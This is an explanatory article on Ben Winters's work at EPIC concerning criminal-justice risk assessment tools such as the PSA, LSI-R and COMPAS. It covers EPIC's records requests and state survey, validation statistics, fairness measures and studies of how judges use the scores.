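# Ben Winters's work at EPIC on risk assessment tools in criminal justice

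## Who is Ben Winters, and what are the tools he studied?

Ben Winters is a US lawyer who works on privacy and on the software that governments and companies use to make decisions about people. In 2019 he began studying risk assessment tools at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington. These tools use facts about a person to score how likely a future event is, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges consult the scores when they set bail or pass sentence, and prison and parole officials use them too. Much of Winters's work was finding out which tools each state used, requesting the documents behind them, and arguing for laws that would open the tools to inspection.

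### Career and main writings

Winters studied at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law in New York, where he was editor-in-chief of a student journal on equal rights. His speaker biography at CPDP, a European privacy conference, also lists an internship in the New York attorney general's internet bureau. He joined EPIC as a fellow of Equal Justice Works, a program that places new lawyers with public-interest groups. The fellowship, supported by the Philip M. Stern Fellowship, ran from 2019 to 2021. He stayed on as counsel and later senior counsel, leading EPIC's AI and Human Rights Project.

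He next worked on algorithmic harm at the Civil Rights Division of the US Justice Department, according to *Ben Winters*, his staff page at the Consumer Federation of America. The federation, an association of consumer groups, hired him in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). He is now its director of AI and data privacy, and in October 2026 it published his post *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*.

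EPIC was founded in 1994. It sues for government records, files briefs in other people's court cases and lobbies for privacy law. On June 15, 2016, it sent the Justice Department a request for records on risk assessment tools under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law that lets anyone demand government documents. It also obtained extensive records from Missouri and Wisconsin that year, and in March 2017 it sued over the federal request. When Winters joined, EPIC's work on these tools was three years old and its federal lawsuit was on appeal.

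Most of his contribution is in two texts. EPIC's *Liberty at Risk*, released in July 2020 and updated that September, explains the tools, surveys their use state by state and recommends rules for them. Winters's law-journal article *Layered Opacity* (2022) argues that secrecy surrounds both these tools and predictive policing software, and that each makes the other's harms worse. The article covers the law only through 2020.

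EPIC (2020) announced the first text, *Liberty at Risk*, as the organization's own work, and neither the announcement nor the body of the report names an individual author. The attribution to Winters comes from *Pretrial risk assessment tools under fire for bias*, a Legal Examiner news story that quotes him at length and calls him the report's creator. That is plausible, since EPIC carried out the survey between September 2019 and July 2020, during his fellowship. But the report's positions are EPIC's, and only the article is his alone.

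### From facts to a decision

Most of the argument over these tools concerns the pretrial period, between arrest and trial, when a court decides whether to release someone, set bail or order detention. Later, some tools inform the length of a sentence, while others, like the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a 54-item interview, help prisons, probation officers and parole boards sort people by risk and by need for treatment or supervision. EPIC also writes that scores contribute to findings of guilt or innocence, which is hard to believe because none of the five tools it compares estimates guilt or innocence. The description better fits DNA-matching software, which EPIC's *AI and Human Rights* page also covers.

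At every stage, an employee enters facts about a person's history, called inputs. Each input has a weight, which is how much it counts, and the weighted inputs add up to a score. A decision matrix, a table that each jurisdiction draws up for itself, turns the score into a recommendation, such as release with supervision, for the official who makes the decision.

Developers set the weights using past records of people whom courts released. They look for facts associated with missed hearings or new arrests and give more points to those with stronger links. For the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool developed by the philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, the records covered about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Local policy, not statistical analysis, determines the matrix, so two counties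 can attach different consequences to the same score.

A score of this kind places a person in a group of people with similar records, a certain share of whom missed court or were arrested again. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, an article in The Champion, the magazine of the national criminal defense lawyers' association, reports that between 8.6 and 11 percent of the people whom the PSA flagged for violence had a new arrest for a violent charge within six months of release. That rate may still be higher than everyone else's, but a judge who hears "flagged for violence" could easily imagine a much higher one. The figure also counts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

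EPIC sorts inputs into two kinds. Static factors, such as convictions and earlier arrests, come from past records, and a clerk can usually look them up. Dynamic factors, such as employment, housing, drug use and friends, can change, and someone normally has to ask about them. If a tool uses only static factors, the score doesn't depend on an interviewer's judgment, but it also doesn't change when the defendant finds a job or a stable address. Adding dynamic factors allows the score to reflect such changes, but it also counts poverty and acquaintances against people.

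Winters uses the terms inconsistently. A footnote in *Layered Opacity* defines static factors as records of past convictions and arrests. The passage it supports describes the Justice Department as warning against "static factors", but the examples given are education, socioeconomic status and neighborhood, which are mostly dynamic by the footnote's definition. The warning concerned traits unrelated to the crime, so it does not count against a tool like the PSA in the way it does against the LSI-R.

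### What validation means

A validation study compares a tool's predictions with what the scored people later did. For example, researchers calculate what share of the people who scored 2 missed court, then do the same for those who scored 5. If the tool works, the second share is clearly larger. EPIC wants these studies to use data from where the tool is used, because courts, police and reminder systems differ from county to county.

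One common measure of these tools is the "area under the curve", or AUC. It is the chance that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who missed court than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Coin-tossing would get 0.50 and a perfect ranking 1.00. By the convention that The Champion reports, 0.60 to 0.70 is acceptable and anything above that is good. The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, while the number of people it mislabels depends on where somebody draws the line between low and high risk. The article therefore misreads the AUC when it concludes that even the best tools err 30 to 40 percent of the time.

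Calling a tool "validated" therefore shows less than it seems to. The term has no standard definition, and many studies never check for differences by race or sex. Researchers can also test the predictions only on people whom courts released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing. And a study can support a tool in general but still find problems with its scale. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) examined PSA scores from arrests in one Illinois county between January 2016 and January 2020. The lab, a research group at Harvard Law School, found weak evidence that the steps on the failure-to-appear scale were uneven, so that moving up one level did not always mean a similar rise in missed hearings.

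### A worked example: the PSA

The PSA uses nine factors, the person's age and eight others from the current case and past records. It produces separate results for failure to appear, new arrest, and new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists every weight. The organization promotes the tool with money from Arnold Ventures.

Take an invented defendant, a man of 30 whom police arrest for shoplifting. He has one misdemeanor conviction and no other open case. Last year he missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant. Four of the nine factors count toward failure to appear:

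| Factor | Points available | His answer | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | No 0, yes 1 | No | 0 |
| Any prior conviction | No 0, yes 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | None 0, one 2, two or more 4 | One | 2 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | No 0, yes 1 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **0 to 7** | | **3** |

A second table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. Zero points become a 1, one point a 2, two points a 3, three or four points a 4, five or six points a 5, and seven points a 6. His three points give him a score of 4.

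A second missed hearing last year would bring him to five points and a scaled score of 5. If his one missed hearing had happened three years ago, he would have two points and a scaled score of 3. An open case would bring him to four points, but his scaled score would stay at 4. On the new-arrest scale, a pending charge alone carries three points, so the same open case would raise his score from 2 to 4. Neither scale takes into account why he missed the hearing.

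The score still has no consequence until the county's matrix turns it into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells jurisdictions to write a matrix before they start using the tool. His county's matrix might recommend "release with text-message reminders" for someone with a 4 for failure to appear and a 2 for new arrest, while the next county's might require weekly visits to a pretrial officer for the same scores. Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment* leaflet ties scores to named release levels, including release on recognizance, which means release on a promise to return. In principle, the judge can depart from the matrix's recommendation.

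### Open and secret arithmetic

Anyone could do that sum by hand, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires automated scoring to avoid human error. It also requires each court report to show the person's answers on all nine factors alongside the three results. A defense lawyer who sees that a missed hearing happened 25 months ago, not 23, can therefore point out the mistake and work out exactly how much it raised the client's scores.

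Equivant (formerly Northpointe) sells COMPAS, a tool used at several stages of a case. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire of more than 100 items, and the company treats its formula as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the developer does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The defendant, Eric Loomis, could check whether his answers were correct but could not find out how much each one had added to his score.

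Despite the secrecy around these tools, Winters says they are "rarely the complex machine learning algorithms" that people have in mind when they discuss AI, and some simply tally a series of inputs. He applies principles from AI policy to them because they raise the same questions about who chose the inputs and who can contest the result. For a simple point system, publishing the factors, weights and cutoffs would let an outsider reproduce any score.

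### The case for the tools

Supporters of the tools compare them with money bail, which courts used before and many still use. Under money bail, a court sets a sum, and a person who cannot pay it stays in jail, however little danger they pose. Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants*, a law-review article on pretrial detention, cites research on Philadelphia between 2006 and 2013, which found that 40 percent of defendants with bail of $500 or less remained in custody. Someone can lose a job or a home after two days in jail. According to Legal Examiner, Arnold Ventures argues that this system lets dangerous people with money buy their way out while it holds poor people who pose little risk.

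The other argument for the tools concerns judges, who often decide on release in seconds. Alison Shames, co-director of Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, told the same outlet that without a tool the decision depends on things like skin color, attitude in court and who has come to support the defendant. The PSA gives every judge the same information, computed in the same way. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm*, partly funded by Arnold Ventures, concluded that courts without such tools often judge risk poorly and jail people unnecessarily. It also acknowledged that even an unbiased tool can contribute to racially unequal results.

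The criticism of money bail is well founded, but it is less clear whether risk assessment tools fix the problem. After Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) describes. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson attributed this to judges drifting back to their old habits, and a researcher at a Kentucky policy center also saw judges overriding the tool's findings.

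Winters accepts that jurisdictions often adopt the tools in the hope of reforming bail. He told Legal Examiner that EPIC does not "condone their use" but wants them heavily regulated where courts do use them, with public documentation and regular independent validation. Asked what courts should do instead, he said legislatures should write a presumption of release into law.

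## What did the public-records requests reveal?

EPIC's longest dispute over these records was with the US Justice Department, mostly before Winters arrived. Marc Rotenberg, Alan Butler and John Davisson were the lawyers on the appeal. Winters's time at EPIC began with the state survey, which produced a national table and some revealing documents from prisons in Idaho and Nebraska.

### EPIC v. DOJ

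In its June 2016 request, EPIC asked for validation studies, inquiries about the need for such studies, policies on using risk scores in sentencing, contracts with the companies that sell the tools, and source code. EPIC sued in March 2017. According to EPIC's *Joint Appendix* (2019), the collected court papers for the appeal, the department eventually released 359 pages, 128 of them redacted in part, and withheld another 2,363 in full.

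In 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, to study possible bias in risk assessment tools. EPIC sued the Justice Department for the study, among other documents, and in November 2017 was still complaining that the department had missed a court deadline to release it (EPIC, 2017). In December, EPIC reported that the department had conceded that the commission had never produced a study. The e-mails that the department did release revealed a different document, a 2014 paper on predictive analytics written for the White House.

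The dispute narrowed to that paper, the research and briefing material behind it, and two e-mails. In August 2018 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for the department on all of them. In a motion to end the appeal early, the department said he had ruled that the paper was covered by the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice prepared for a president's decisions (DOJ, 2018). The department had also invoked the deliberative process privilege, which protects an agency's internal discussions before a decision.

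EPIC appealed that October, arguing that neither the appeals court in Washington nor the Supreme Court had ever let an agency invoke the presidential privilege on its own in a FOIA case. The appeals court refused in March 2019 to end the case early, but it never ruled on this argument because the two sides settled. On March 20, 2020, EPIC (2020) announced that it had obtained the paper and would receive attorneys' fees.

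*Predictive Analytics in Law Enforcement* warns against sentencing people "based on historical data about other people". The department wrote that sentences should rest "primarily on the defendant's own conduct and criminal history". It also opposed adjusting a prison term merely because other offenders with similar demographic profiles were likely to commit crimes. In *Liberty at Risk*, EPIC comments that risk assessment tools "do exactly this". That is too sweeping, because the PSA is a pretrial tool and scores people mostly on their own records, though its weights are derived from other people's cases. The comment fits better when a judge consults COMPAS at sentencing.

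Most of the paper is about predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Techdirt's *FOIA'ed DOJ Report Points Out The Downsides Of Relying On 'Predictive Policing'* quotes the paper's account of a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. Property crime fell about 35 percent relative to comparison districts over four months, then returned to those districts' level once the police scaled back. The Justice Department noted that using data to decide where to send officers had raised fewer concerns than other uses.

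EPIC and Winters both blurred that distinction. The words "individual liberty is at stake" come from the passage on sentencing. EPIC (2020) applied them to predictive policing in an April 7, 2020, notice announcing a follow-up request for records on the federally funded programs that the paper describes. Winters applied them to statistical analysis throughout the criminal justice system. He had a stronger argument when he pointed to the questions the department had posed in 2014, such as whether a tool improves public safety compared with existing methods and whether it widens disparities. He wrote that most of them were still unanswered six years later.

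### A survey of the states

For its survey of 2019 and 2020, EPIC combined public sources with requests under open-records laws. There was no official list to start from. EPIC posted documents it had obtained from nine jurisdictions: the District of Columbia, Georgia, Idaho, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Vermont and Wisconsin. The survey presumably relied on public sources for most of the country.

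The resulting table has columns for the state, the tool and how widely officials use it, and whether a validation study exists. The September 2020 version has 51 rows, covering 49 states, the District of Columbia and the federal system. North Dakota is missing without explanation. In the validation column, 38 rows have "Yes", five have "Unknown", four have "In Progress" and two have "N/A". Vermont has the only plain "No", and Mississippi has a note about a legal requirement.

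The table supports EPIC's statement that almost every state uses these tools, but "uses" covers a great deal. Alabama's entry is for one county, while Kentucky's is for the whole state. Comparing the table with the web version that EPIC last updated in February 2020 also gives some reason for caution:

| State | Web table, February 2020 | Report, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Under debate, "not used yet" | COMPAS and LS/CMI, a relative of the LSI-R, both statewide |
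| Nebraska | Test site for a federal tool; validation "Yes" | STRONG-R; validation "Yes" |
| New Hampshire | Ohio Risk Assessment System; validation "Yes (2017)" | Tool "Yes"; validation "N/A" |
| Maine | ODARA; validation "Unknown" | ODARA; validation "Yes" |

Some of these changes are corrections. The change log shows that EPIC revised the Massachusetts entry in October 2021, although the cover still has the 2020 date. The earlier entry may have referred only to pretrial tools. New Hampshire's entry lost both the name of the tool and the year of the study. In Nebraska's row, the tool changed but the "Yes" stayed, so it is hard to know what the "Yes" referred to. Maine's row describes ODARA as a tool for sex offenders, but the legend beside the table gives its full name as the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment.

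EPIC's clearest mistake concerns a Mississippi law, House Bill 585, which requires the state to validate its prison risk tool every three years. EPIC dates the law to 2017 in the table, 2018 in the text and 2019 in an endnote, but the legislature passed it in 2014. The correct date strengthens EPIC's complaint, because EPIC had found no published study six years after the law passed, not three.

Even a correct "Yes" means only that someone tested a tool at some point. The District of Columbia's is based on an independent local study that included a report on predictive bias. Missouri's is based partly on a study published in 2009, and Virginia's supporting documents date back to 2001. Florida has one "Yes" for three tools: the PSA in one county, COMPAS for sentencing statewide, and a state-built tool being piloted in six counties. Idaho also has a "Yes", but its row omits the LSI-R, which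 EPIC describes elsewhere in the same report as validated in 2002 and 2015, "but not locally or regularly".

So the 38 doesn't tell us how many places had good evidence for their tools. EPIC understood this, because it recommended regular, independent studies with local data. It also warned that practices varied locally and changed constantly. The table would have been much more useful if it had listed the year of each study and who conducted it.

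EPIC last logged a change to the list in October 2021, and the web version is now in EPIC's archive with a notice that it may be out of date. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research has published a map of jurisdictions, but only for the PSA. It is unclear whether anyone has a complete national list for 2026.

### Idaho's 54 questions

The table could show that a state used a tool, but EPIC needed the form itself to see which questions were used to assess a person. Idaho's corrections department released its LSI-R scoresheet in late 2019. The sheet has 54 yes-or-no items in ten areas: criminal history, education and employment, finances, family, accommodation, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, emotional health, and attitude. Each "yes" indicates risk and adds one point. For some items, the interviewer also rates the person's strengths, and those ratings go into a separate protective score.

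Someone can collect six points without any reference to a crime:

| Item on the scoresheet | Area | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Currently unemployed | Education and employment | 1 |
| Frequently unemployed | Education and employment | 1 |
| Never employed for a full year | Education and employment | 1 |
| Reliance on social assistance | Finances | 1 |
| Three or more address changes last year | Accommodation | 1 |
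| High-crime neighborhood | Accommodation | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A person with three earlier convictions gets three points for them, one for having any, one for having two or more, and one for having three or more. The sheet also has bands for each area, and the points for moving house and for the neighborhood are enough to put a person in the "moderate/high" band for accommodation. How much six points matter overall depends on Idaho's cutoffs for the total score.

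These questions are useful because an officer who learns that a man has never held a job for a year can send him to job training. But the same answer also raises his risk score, so his need for help becomes a reason to treat him as more dangerous. The sheet doesn't distinguish between someone who refuses work and someone who can't find any.

EPIC classifies the LSI-R as dynamic, which is only partly true of Idaho's version. Eighteen of the 54 items are coded "E", apparently for "ever", and most of those points are permanent. A woman fired once at 19 would still have a point for it at 45.

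Other items, such as whether a person "could make better use of time", depend on the interviewer's opinion. Winters reports that interviewers have an hour for all 54 questions and are trained with a target of 80 percent consistency with each other. If that means agreeing on 80 percent of the items, two interviewers could meet the target and still disagree on about 11 answers, nearly twice the six points in the table. His description of the form is less reliable, because he lists age and sex among its inputs, but the sheet has no item for sex and includes age only in connection with a first arrest.

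### Nebraska's miscoded crimes

The Nebraska records are about mistakes in the operation of STRONG-R, a risk and needs assessment that the state's prisons department bought from a company called Vant4ge. Zachary Hamilton, a researcher at Washington State University, created the models behind it. The main document is an e-mail thread from July 2017, Wooten and Koebernick's *RE* (2019). Its title comes from the subject line, and 2019 is the year it was released to EPIC. Jeff Wooten was an executive officer in the department. Doug Koebernick, the state legislature's inspector general of corrections, wanted to know whether anyone had raised concerns about the tool's validity.

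Wooten sent him a list of problems, compiled from colleagues' answers. Errors in the software's "Severity Index", which ranks crimes by seriousness, affected the final scores. Some crimes counted under the wrong question. For example, a first-degree arson conviction scored as an earlier assault. Other crimes counted under the right question but with the wrong weight. According to the list, only a review of every state criminal statute could fix this.

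The software offered only state statutes, so when a prisoner had a conviction under a city ordinance, staff either left it out or chose the state crime that seemed closest. For "Disorderly Conduct", some staff entered "Official Misconduct", a crime that public officials commit in their jobs. The writer knew of 12 common ordinances that staff were skipping or replacing, with an "unknown effect" on the scores. Trainers were also teaching the tool inconsistently.

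Meanwhile, the department was scoring people in large numbers. In late June, Wooten had reported meeting a July 1 target for assessments, and the department planned to assess everyone then in the state's prisons by December 10.

Hamilton thought the "Official Misconduct" entries did not change a prisoner's risk, and the department had scheduled a working conference for August 2 to 5 to correct the remaining problems. Yet a few hours after sending the list, Wooten wrote that the department had "no questions as to validity", and attached research by Hamilton. A validation study on Nebraska's own prisoners would have to wait until the three-year mark, when there would be enough data.

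Koebernick had already told Hamilton in July 2016 that many people believed the tool was not validated, as recorded in Hamilton and Koebernick's *STRONG-R* (2019). Winters quotes Hamilton's answer in a footnote to support the complaint that a tool can pass as accurate if it does better than a coin toss. Hamilton did call beating chance the primary criterion for a validated tool, but he went on to argue that it was not enough and that a tool should also predict better than its competitors.

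EPIC and Winters handled these e-mails carelessly. EPIC (2019) wrongly called STRONG-R a pretrial tool and Wooten the head of the agency. Winters describes the thread as an exchange with the tool's developer, but the other party was the legislature's inspector. His long quotation leaves out Hamilton's view of the "Official Misconduct" entries. It also drops "not" from the sentence about staff who had not entered ordinance convictions, which reverses its meaning.

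The e-mails still support Winters's conclusion that government software has bugs like any other software, and that a bug in a risk assessment tool can deprive someone of their freedom. They don't show how many prisoners received a wrong score, or whether the errors mostly raised or lowered scores. A conviction that staff left out would more likely have lowered a score than raised it.

### What kept the rest closed

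Winters traces the secrecy around these tools to government contracts, exemptions in open-records laws, and trade-secret claims in court. The contract comes first, and the agency buying a tool often accepts the seller's confidentiality terms. The people the tool will score have no part in the negotiation.

Outside EPIC, Lipton (2019), in *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, asked New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services in November 2019 for its records on that tool. The division gave eight successive target dates, from March to December 2020. It eventually provided validation research and a partly redacted training manual, and promised to send the contracts separately. It said it had no records of the algorithm, the code or the input data. A stronger open-records law would not have helped Lipton get the code, because an agency can't release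 code it never received, but a contract requiring the company to deliver it might have.

In Nebraska, by contrast, Koebernick asked whether Vant4ge was withholding its scoring matrix as proprietary, and Wooten replied that the company was "totally open" with the department, although the department could not yet run its own reports. People inside the government knew about the tool's flaws, but the public did not learn of them until EPIC obtained the e-mails in 2019.

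Even when an agency has the information, an exemption may block its release. FOIA protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court widened that protection in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp sales. For decades, Winters explains, the government had to show that disclosure would cause competitive harm. After the ruling, it could be enough that a company kept the information private and had some assurance that the government would do the same. Justice Department guidance went further, allowing officials to presume that information was protected if the company customarily kept it private and the government had given no sign that it would publish it. So if an agency doesn't mention disclosure when it signs a contract, that can help defeat a records request years later.

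Still, *Argus Leader* accounts for little of what EPIC failed to get. The ruling interprets the federal act, but most of the tools in the survey belong to states and counties, whose laws have commercial exemptions of varying breadth. EPIC's federal lawsuit concerned privileges for advice within the government rather than company secrets.

In court, a defendant has a more direct claim to see how a tool works, but the company may respond that its method is a trade secret. Eric Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighed his answers. A common compromise is a protective order, which lets one defendant's side examine the material but forbids them to share it. Winters takes up law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba's criticism that this arrangement creates "silos" of transparency. A defense team that finds an error like Nebraska's arson code can't warn the next defendant, who has to seek access separately.

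## Do his arguments about secrecy, validation and bias hold up?

### Secrecy and the Loomis ruling

Winters objects to secrecy on the grounds that people can't contest a score without knowing how it was calculated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a version of that argument in *Loomis*. A judge had consulted a COMPAS report before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. Loomis said this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. According to EPIC, he claimed a right to a sentence based on accurate information and his own case, but COMPAS used a secret calculation based on other people's cases.

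The court accepted much of this but still ruled against Loomis. It conceded that COMPAS bases its predictions on group data, and it told judges to use the tool cautiously. But it considered the sentence individual enough because the sentence was not based on the report alone. As for secrecy, Loomis could check his answers and had the same copy of the report as the judge, according to the passage Winters quotes.

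That reasoning is weak, and Winters is right about COMPAS. If the judge and the defendant saw the same report, the judge wasn't hiding anything, but neither could tell whether COMPAS had weighed the answers sensibly. Judges always have other information about a defendant, so a rule against relying only on a secret score forbids very little.

His argument doesn't apply to every tool, though. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) notes that the PSA, its design documents and its validation studies are public. EPIC's state survey lists the PSA in 22 of its 51 rows and COMPAS in only five. Winters's claim that governments and contractors go to great lengths to hide the details "in most cases" fits COMPAS and the LSI-R better than it fits the PSA, the most common pretrial tool.

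But a public formula helps a defendant only if he or his lawyer sees the score in time to object. The Intercept reports that in some places the defendant's lawyer never receives it. It also describes Demontez Campbell, a Kentucky man who spent six months in jail because he couldn't pay $15,000 bail, and then pleaded guilty. The article attributes his "moderate" rating partly to his lack of a local address. Yet Kentucky had switched to the PSA in 2013, years before his arrest, and the PSA doesn't consider a defendant's address. Apparently, even with the formula published, neither he nor the reporter clearly understood his score.

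*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic example from four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing and no statement from the defense. A lawyer could have recalculated the PSA score, but only after the judge had used it.

### Validation and the 50 percent remark

Winters also argues that courts rely on scores that nobody has properly tested. He cites a 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that then endorsed the tools. Only 45 percent of the jurisdictions surveyed had done a validation study. In a second survey, Mapping Pretrial Injustice, 28 percent had done one with local data in the past five years. Another 21 percent had last done one five to ten years earlier, 9 percent used studies more than ten years old, and 21 percent used data from somewhere else.

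These figures are compatible with the 38 "Yes" entries in EPIC's table, since a state could get a "Yes" for just one tested tool. But the second survey was small. According to The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration*, the two advocacy groups that ran it interviewed officials at 38 pretrial agencies and got e-mailed answers from 18 more. If all 56 answered the question about validation, 28 percent is about 16 agencies. The groups' database covers more than 1,000 counties, so the survey gives only a rough idea of national practice.

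Winters also says that in many validation studies "better than 50% accurate means accurate", and calls that bar worrisome. His source is the Nebraska e-mail about beating a coin toss. He confuses the share of correct predictions with the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk and is 0.50 when the ranking is no better than chance.

The share of correct predictions can be very different from the AUC. Suppose 10 out of 100 people will miss court. A tool that labels everyone low risk is correct for 90 of them, but its AUC is 0.50 because it gives everyone the same score. Another tool ranks all 100 perfectly, so its AUC is 1.00. If the county flags the 50 highest-ranked people as high risk, it catches all ten who will miss court but also flags 40 who would have come, so only 60 of the 100 labels are correct.

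So 50 percent is not a pass mark for accuracy, and by the convention described earlier an AUC becomes acceptable only at 0.60. Winters could have made the stronger complaint that a tool can rank people fairly well and still be wrong about most of those it marks as dangerous. The Department of Justice cites one state's comparison of several pretrial tools, in which only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offense. The Intercept reports that in Cook County, Illinois, 99 percent of the released defendants whom the PSA rated high risk faced no new violent charge, virtually the same figure as for people with lower scores.

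His demand for local studies has held up well. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) studied the tool in Dane County, Wisconsin. They found that people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores, which the county could not have learned from a national study.

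### Arrest records and the feedback loop

The argument about bias starts from the point that arrest records are a skewed measure of crime. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, quoted in The Appeal, points out that most crimes never lead to an arrest, and that the records miss more crime by white people than by Black people. A tool that learns from arrests therefore partly predicts whom the police will arrest again. Winters gives the example of San Francisco, where Black people were 5.2 percent of the population but 37.8 percent of arrests. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to policing and how much to offending, and Winters himself calls the true rate of offending "inherently unascertainable".

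Arrest records can also mislead in less familiar ways. In *Efficiency vs. Equity*, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) describe how the Static Risk Assessment gave people convicted of murder lower scores because they were seldom arrested again, though many of them were still in prison.

Winters's own contribution is connecting these records to predictive policing. Software sends officers to places, or toward people, with many past arrests. The officers then make more arrests, which raise risk scores. A higher score can lead to jail or stricter supervision, which makes it harder to keep a job or an apartment, and some tools then count the lost job toward the score too.

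Winters has evidence for part of this loop. Chicago's police spent ten years and more than $3.8 million on models that estimated who would be involved in a shooting, and officers began citing the scores in arrest reports to justify arrests. But he doesn't follow any of those arrests into a later risk assessment, so he shows that the full loop is plausible, but not how often it happens or how much it changes scores.

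The PSA is also less affected by policing than he suggests. It relies mainly on convictions and missed hearings, so an arrest that ends without a conviction counts only while the charge is pending. Policing affects the new-arrest scale more directly through the outcome it predicts, which is another arrest. The failure-to-appear scale avoids that problem. Winters is wrong to say that these tools categorize people by race. Early ones did, according to the Department of Justice, but modern ones don't. Factors such as housing and income can still partly stand in for race.

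### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

The best-known evidence of bias comes from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, which in 2016 compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. This is a different measure of bias, so both findings can be correct.

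ProPublica measured the false-positive rate, the share of people who were flagged among those who didn't reoffend. Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who reoffended. Suppose that in each of two hypothetical groups of 100 people, a tool flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of those it flags do reoffend. By these two standards, the tool works equally well in both groups.

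| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| **False-positive rate** | **20/50 = 40%** | **12/70 = about 17%** |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B, though a flag indicates the same risk in both groups. If the county raised the threshold for group A to close that gap, a flag would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups. The Department of Justice cites proofs that, under realistic assumptions, no tool can meet several such standards of fairness at once.

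This weakens the claim that unequal false-positive rates prove a tool defective. A judge whose predictions were equally accurate would produce the same gap. But it doesn't show that the tools are fair, because in practice the 50 and the 30 would be counts of arrests. If police watch group A more closely, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and it affects the scores of people who have committed no new offense.

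More recent research hasn't settled how common the problem is. Atkinson and Casagrande reviewed 56 studies and report that 79 percent concluded that the tools can or do contribute to bias. That figure combines studies that found bias with studies that found only that it was possible. In addition, 36 of the studies used the same Broward County data, and only 12 reported bias without using COMPAS as an example. The review also has mistakes, including a statement that the federal government developed the PSA. It shows researchers' reliance on one county's data more clearly than it shows how many tools are biased.

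### When judges get the scores

Even an accurate and fair score has no effect if judges ignore it. Kentucky's early gains from risk assessment, described above, had mostly faded by 2016. One reason, according to Megan Stevenson's research cited in The Appeal, is that the tool recommended release without bail in 90 percent of cases, but judges followed that advice in 29 percent. The Intercept reports that a later study found judges overrode "moderate" scores to impose cash bail more often when the defendant was Black.

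Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found something similar in Virginia, where judges see risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, summarizes their results. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young people despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not occur. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes their estimate that following the tool strictly would have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for the young.

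Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone, so researchers had to separate the tool's effect from other changes at the time. Dane County instead ran an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, in which court commissioners saw the PSA and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. Staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the resulting assignment "essentially randomized".

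The commissioners did respond to the PSA. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, commissioners released 45 percent without cash bail when they had the PSA and 58 percent when they didn't. But Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in new crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it.

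They suggest two possible explanations. The PSA may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, or bail itself may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another. If so, even a perfect score could not have helped much.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data from the same experiment to compare the PSA's recommendations with the commissioners' decisions. The paper counted a decision as wrong if, for example, it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Seeing the PSA did not reduce the commissioners' errors. Automatically following its recommendations would have produced more errors than leaving the decisions to the commissioners, mainly by imposing unnecessary bail.

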